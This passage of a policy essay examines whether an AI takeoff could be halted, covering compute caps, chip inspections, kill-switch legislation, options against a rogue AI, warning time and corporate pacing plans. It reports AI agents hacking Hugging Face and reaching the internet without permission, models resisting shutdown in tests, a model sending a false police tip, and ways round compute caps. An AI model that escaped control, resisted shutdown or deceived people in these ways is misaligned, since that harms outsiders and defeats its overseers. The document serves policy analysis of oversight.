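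Owners could keep using these chips to run existing models. Inspectors would work on site, with help from tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to turn the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they were off. Controls built into the chips would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

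The hardest part is finding the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit is 16, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

Governments may also keep chips at military sites that they won't open to foreigners. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that even a state with nothing to hide would have to convince its rivals that this was true. The START treaties offer some precedent for such openness. Despite deep mistrust, Washington and Moscow agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But chips are harder to check than missiles, because an inspector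 can't see from the outside what a chip is doing.

Keeping the chips intact preserves the benefits of existing AI, but a state could then leave the agreement and quickly start a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. If members dismantled their chips and factories instead, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much longer to respond.

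### A large training run

A training run is a good target for a shutdown because it is so big. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. A company can stop its own run at any time, and a government with the legal power could order it to. Most proposals limit the amount of computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities, since nobody can reliably predict those before training.

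The draft agreement sets these limits for new models:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

For existing models, the agreement would forbid further training that used more than 10²³ operations. These numbers fit the limit on unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

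The ban is strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times that many. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and four of those set limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest limit would have allowed Grok 4. Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, so there is no obvious way to choose between these limits.

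### How a computing cap wears out

The right cap on training operations, whatever it is today, will fall as software improves, because developers will be able to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose training efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. After t years, a fixed cap of C operations would allow a model that would have needed C × 2.5ᵗ operations when the cap began.

Efficiency doubles every ln 2/0.92, or about 0.75 years, and each doubling makes the cap half as strict. If regulators set the cap at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous, their safety margin disappears after ln 10/0.92, or about two and a half years.

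The rate is uncertain, however. The figure of 2.5 is Tadepalli's estimate, which rests mainly on the cost of running models, whereas a cap depends on the cost of training them. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The rate makes a large difference to how long a cap lasts:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the cap to lose half its force | Life of a tenfold margin | Time until 16 chips can do the work of 100,000 |
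|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 2.1 years |

The last column shows roughly when a training run that now needs one of the world's largest data centres could fit on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. It assumes that the chips and the length of the run stay the same.

A low cap might last longer than these figures suggest. If most past gains depended on large-scale training, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a cap that keeps runs small would also rule out many of those gains.

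But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways developers can get round a cap without training a large model from scratch. They can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, give a model more computing power while it answers, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation. They might also spread one run over many small clusters, though that is still technically difficult.

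Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and check where they work. If the restrictions cut the growth rate from 0.92 to 0.46 a year, a tenfold margin would last five years instead of two and a half.

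Tracking researchers helps much less once AI can do the research itself, and Barnett thinks this would make a halt far harder. AI already does a substantial part of the research at leading companies, so the best time to introduce such a ban may be passing.

### Using a new model for AI research

The most direct way to interrupt recursive self-improvement is to keep each new model out of AI research. A company can do this immediately by withdrawing its researchers' access to the model. It could also delay their access, as Amodei has proposed, or limit the computing power it uses for AI research. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks limits on research computing are more promising than rules that block models above a certain level of capability.

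At this point the company has almost all the power, because outsiders usually can't see how it uses a model internally. Amodei and Lifland think the government should be able to block internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk. Lifland expects these decisions to be contentious because nobody yet has a good way to measure the risk.

It is also hard to decide which uses to forbid. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make calculations on their chips more efficient. This work speeds up research a little, but few people would call it dangerous. A ban on research use would need to distinguish it from more consequential work, even when the same model did both.

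Once a dangerous model exists, limits on large data centres no longer contain it, because it can run on a few chips. Deleting it doesn't fully solve the problem. Even the largest open models have weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of only about a terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. During training, companies spread copies over many chips and save many intermediate versions. Verifying deletion is an unsolved problem, according to Barnett, so a company could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone creates a model that can do most AI research.

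### Public release

Most people use the leading models over the internet, while the models stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw them quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to do something similar by using export controls to temporarily block access to its new models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

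The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would create a more specific power. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and a company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

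Blocking a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop a takeoff inside the company. It could even free chips for research, because the company would no longer need them to serve customers. Over time, though, losing those customers would leave the company with less money for new chips.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it, modify it and pass it on. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so governments would have to act beforehand. A US proposal described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would ban the release of covered models, including open-source ones, unless their developers took part in federal testing.

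### A system outside its developer's control

In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face. Lawmakers announced the AI Kill Switch Act a few days later (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But the bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Depending on how officials read that exemption, the bill might not have covered OpenAI's incident.

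Ordering the developer to shut a system down works only while the developer controls every computer it runs on. If a rogue AI has copied itself to a few known data centres, the authorities can cut their power. Barnett and colleagues consider this technically straightforward, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a rogue system might not cooperate.

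In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer asks what the United States could do quickly and alone, and examines three options.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

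Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A metal building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so computers in data centres might survive while the power grid failed. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met.

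The second option is to shut down the internet, which would do enormous damage to hospitals, banks and other services. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the United States would need control of many foreign companies at once.
- **Website names.** Thirteen root servers support the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier. But other computers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
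- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, however, as well as satellites and private networks, so some connections would survive.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

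Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could spread through computers and use up the processing power it needs, while others could hunt for copies of it and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but the tools are still highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to defeat the rogue AI that people could lose control of the hunter too. However, the hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to the computers it could break into.

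Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and plan a joint response in advance. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so its conclusion about existing tools doesn't apply to an AI that people catch early.

Vermeer also suggests combining the three options, starting with hunter programs, then shutting down the internet, and using nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The order would matter because shutting down the internet would cut off the hunters as well as the rogue AI, and the explosions could knock out power to the hunters' data centres.

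## How much warning would there be?

An operator can cut the power to a data centre in minutes, but somebody first has to conclude that a takeoff has become dangerous. People would need time to notice the change, measure it, agree on what it means and act, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

### Forecasts of speed

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study, one source for the returns ratio, also estimates how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. The estimate starts from the point when AI can do all of AI research, and it holds the stock of chips fixed. They guess that full automation would at first make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. The pace after that depends on the returns ratio and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would bring more than three years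 of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten years' worth in that time. New chips would speed up progress further, and a severe shortage of chips for experiments would slow it.

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%.

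The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will fully automate coding have changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the date three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it projected a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported little further change.

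Then METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so they think it quite possible that only months will separate the two arrivals. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

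They reached these dates in several ways. If progress continues at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from what staff say about how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They also looked at only the simulated futures from their main model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and the median date among those was February 2027.

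The February date deserves little weight. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, so the date comes from an extreme case of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. Earlier in the year, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had pointed out that the model was fragile. Changing one parameter, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move its forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, and Google DeepMind had reported a steady pace a month before.

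Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The same post reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Their dates differ by a year or more, but neither expects a takeoff to leave decades for a response.

### What a delay costs

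If AI is improving at a steady ten times its old pace, it will make thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace during a three-month delay. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, and thirty months at that rate would lengthen it about 125-fold.

| Delay | At twice the old pace | At three times | At ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
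| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| 11 months | 22 months | 33 months | about 9 years |

If the pace is still rising, AI will progress more during a delay than the table shows. Suppose AI is improving at twice the old rate when the delay begins, and the pace then doubles every three months. In six months, AI would make as much progress as it would have made in about 26 months at the old rate, compared with 12 months if the pace had stayed constant.

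People might notice a speedup in AI progress sooner if it is larger. Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises one point a month, but models vary so much that nobody trusts a departure from the trend until it reaches six points. If the pace doubles, the gap from the old trend widens by one point a month, so people notice after six months, when AI has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old rate. If the pace rises tenfold, the gap widens by nine points a month, so people notice after about 20 days, when AI has made less than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate.

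That works only if people can test new models during those 20 days, and often only the company can see the newest ones. The speed-up at Anthropic was hard to distinguish from a single jump until METR included unreleased models. Debates, court cases and treaty negotiations don't speed up just because AI does, so if AI moved at ten times the old pace, ten times as much progress would happen while they ran. The draft international agreement described earlier would give members 120 days just to find their large clusters of chips, and in that time AI would make more than three years of progress at the old pace.

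### Noticing

People can miss a change because they are watching for a different one. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of an AI catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report's evidence didn't establish this. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a substantial speed-up before full automation. The AI Futures Project had recently lowered its estimate of that kind of speed-up, but by November that speed-up was the main reason for alarm.

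Companies have also been slow to notice what their models do. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times.

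The case is good evidence that a leading company can go for weeks without knowing what its AI has done to outsiders. At Anthropic's present pace, those two months brought about as much progress as four months would have at the old rate. But the case is weak evidence about how long a takeoff would go unnoticed. A company can easily miss one submission to a website among a huge number of automated actions, but its managers follow the pace of their research closely. The case is more relevant to a model that begins to act against its developer's wishes, because the early signs might be just as small and the model might try to hide them.

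Anthropic took even longer to notice a fault in its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, not of automated research, but it means that safeguards can fail for most of a year even at a company that publishes long reports on them.

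### Measuring

When a company does suspect a change, testers often have to work quickly and with tests that are too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without building more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

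To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An assessment like this is fast enough to be useful even if AI progress is ten times as fast as it used to be, but outsiders can do it only with the company's cooperation.

Better tests take longer to build. The Decoder reported that METR's time-horizon measurements become unstable above 16 hours, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. To add month-long tasks, METR would have to time skilled people on them, which takes at least a month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

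METR's assessment inside Anthropic avoided some of these problems by using the company's own data, but it took eleven weeks. At twice the old pace, AI advanced in that time by as much as it used to in about five months. At ten times the old pace, it would have advanced by more than two years' worth, and the models METR assessed would have been long out of date when the results appeared.

### Agreeing what it means

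Companies set thresholds in advance partly to avoid arguing about each new piece of evidence. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, this threshold is met when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, so a speedup due to faster growth in computing power doesn't count.

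In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

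On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had not declared that threshold crossed. That same week, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded that the company had already met the acceleration threshold.

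Sixteen weeks passed between 15 July and METR's review. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic had a figure close to two in August, so very little of this delay came from failing to notice the speed-up. The figure was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. Even a careful outside assessment could not settle this, because METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

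This doesn't show that Anthropic concealed a dangerous takeoff. METR said only that a crossing was plausible, and an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But if the threshold had marked the last safe moment to stop, the same argument over 1.97 and 2 would have used up time needed to stop safely.

### Would there be an alarm?

Many people who doubt that a takeoff could be stopped expect no clear warning. Mowshowitz argues that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one identifiable moment, and that people would probably gradually lose the ability to change course. There could still be a point of no return, but people might recognise it only afterwards.

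Even with better theory and every measurement it knows how to make, a company might not be able to tell which kind of growth its AI progress was following. Ord warns that near the boundary between kinds of growth, tiny differences lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. The company could still tell that progress had become fast, and Ord thinks even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous.

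The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may commit to measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Anthropic's threshold has the same problem on a small scale. A rule that applied as soon as the range of plausible estimates included two would have taken effect sooner, but would also produce more false alarms. If the rule had required the whole range to be above two, it would still not have taken effect in November.

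The usual reply is that a gradual takeoff would bring many smaller warnings first, and the events of 2026 support this. In July, an OpenAI agent triggered the hack of Hugging Face. People also had several chances to learn that AI research was speeding up. Anthropic estimated its speed-up at close to two in August, and according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more in September. METR published its assessment in November, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days.

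Observers drew different conclusions from METR's finding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since the companies had been describing much the same thing for months. When a warning ends harmlessly, as when a tip goes to spam, people may also expect the next one to be harmless.

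The reply works best if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Ord warns that RSI could produce larger jumps between releases and so remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. If a company kept releasing a model every two months while progress became ten times as fast, each release would contain twenty months of progress at the old rate. That is as much as ten earlier releases combined, and the public would never see the nine intermediate models.

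### Reporting generation times

If leading companies reported their generation times, as Ord proposes, some of these changes could become visible earlier. A company already knows how long its last model took to develop, so it doesn't need a hard enough test to find out. It could report this without revealing its algorithms, which was the risk Anthropic cited for redacting much of METR's evidence. Regulators could also see from the figure how often improvements can compound.

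Regulators would need a common definition of generation time, because companies develop several models at once and could disagree about when work on each began. They would also need to know how much each round improves the AI. A company that used better software to train a stronger model in the same time would report no change in generation time, even though its progress had sped up. The reports would also have to cover models used only inside the company, since those may be the ones doing the research.

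Regulators would also need reports quickly. If companies reported every three months and took another month to prepare the figures, regulators could be working with information four months old. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, they would be behind by what used to be eight months of progress, which might be tolerable. If it were ten times as fast, they would be behind by what used to be more than three years of progress, so companies would have to report more often as the time between AI generations shrank.

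## Would anyone stop it in time?

People who could stop a takeoff might choose not to. The US government and OpenAI halted leading AI systems a total of three times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what makes people act and how long they keep the systems stopped.

The US government moved quickly. Cai and Haslett report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Politico, 2026) that in June, two days after Anthropic publicly released its new model Fable, Amazon's chief executive warned the White House that users could get round the model's safeguards. Officials spent a day urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls that forced it to. Two of America's most capable models were then offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

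OpenAI paused its own training twice, for two weeks in late July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after another agent got onto the internet without permission, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the second pause at 11 days. The company tightened security and barred internet access before it resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

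All three stops followed a specific security worry, and none lasted longer than about three weeks. A takeoff could be harder to act on, because faster research isn't a fault that engineers can fix in two weeks. People might have to hold back for months or years even though nothing was visibly broken.

### Reasons to carry on

A company that stops alone expects its rivals to overtake it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In a comment on that post, Roger Dearnaley argues that if a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when it leads and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone looks like a mistake.

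Some people want companies to stop unilaterally and explain publicly why, a policy known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Scott Alexander has argued against it. The mathematician Olle Häggström supports it, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do.

Dearnaley's numbers can support either stopping or continuing, depending on how rivals would respond. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95% if every company stopped. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than about a 57% chance of persuading all the others to stop. The calculation also depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, and if every company believes this about itself, none of them will stop.

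Evidence of danger can also support more than one response. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning to every leading company, but admits it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it happened at one company. People who blame poor containment could support a two-week pause to improve it, while those who think the attack shows a deeper fault in how models behave would want a much longer stop.

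Money is another reason a company might not stop on its own. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. The company will probably have to keep growing fast to pay for them, and customers would leave if its models stopped improving while others got better. A halt that bound every company would hurt Anthropic less, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

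A halt that lasted longer than America's lead would need China's agreement. Washington has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but it also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the chip controls, and predicts something in between. Strict controls would lengthen America's lead and so give it more time to slow down alone. But they might also make Beijing suspect that a proposed halt was another way to hold China back.

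### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

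He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace, and that they then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend.

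The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had taken the opposite view two days earlier.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer.

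Anthropic is trying a shorter version. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will keep each model that advances the frontier out of such research for 14 days after training. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff are moving from work on more capable models to safety projects.

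Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The year or two Amodei hoped for in September is longer than his estimate of the United States' lead over China. An American slowdown of that length would probably let Chinese companies catch up unless they slowed down too or chip controls held them back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. But Anthropic also hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will draw others into a "race to the top", and Mowshowitz replies that it also draws them into a race to superintelligence, while even the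 best safety practices remain woefully inadequate.

### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimated what the waiting periods would achieve if companies applied them to every new model throughout a takeoff. Lifland gives these median delays, from wide ranges:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
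|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Only the large training run has to wait while research continues, so the run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic has learned since November. The group's main model had recently implied very low odds of the speed-up that METR then found, so its estimates are probably better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

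Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If the point of no return is six generations of Claude away, and nothing happens during each 14-day wait, Anthropic's policy gains 84 days. He calls even that optimistic. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when he should stop the car. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do.

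A waiting period would matter more in a very fast takeoff, because it sets a minimum time between generations. If each generation doubled capability and then had to wait 90 days, capability could grow at most about 17-fold a year, however quickly the AI worked. A 14-day wait would allow growth of up to about 70 million-fold, which is no practical limit. But a company might avoid either wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant advances. The AI Futures Project's figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement and starts in January 2027, which Lifland calls generous.

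Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

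The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, better chip controls and an American slowdown might provide almost enough time. The group thinks researchers need many years, longer than any American lead could last. Its own plan is also weak here, because unless China joined, the initial pause could last only about as long as the lead, and negotiators would have only that long to reach an agreement.

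### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

OpenAI was already asking for someone to slow the AI race in early September (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also taken staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. In *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, The Information doubted that all the leading developers would agree on one of them.

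On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such an agreement would create the kind of ceiling that, according to the argument from natural limits, exists in nature. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

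OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Any developer can calculate it. But training a model on problems with checkable answers, or giving it more computing power while it answers, can make it much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A limit based only on perplexity might therefore let the intelligence gap grow unnoticed.

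The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and that its 11-day pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". If a pause that short set OpenAI back, a company is unlikely to stop alone for a year.

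### Promises and practice

Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety cited that decision when it organised a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic announced the delay to its training run, though no promise required it.

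The delay offers some protection, since six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months, but a rule would offer more. Outsiders can hold a company to account if it has promised to stop at a stated level of danger, whereas Anthropic was free to skip this delay and can skip the next one. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to find out.

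Leading companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps could help people notice a dangerous takeoff sooner, but safety teams and auditors can't stop one without the authority to do so.

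The US government has begun to develop that authority. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October the administration had not yet published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Some employees of AI companies also support stronger action. In July more than 1,000 of them signed a letter asking for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

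### Two earlier cases of restraint

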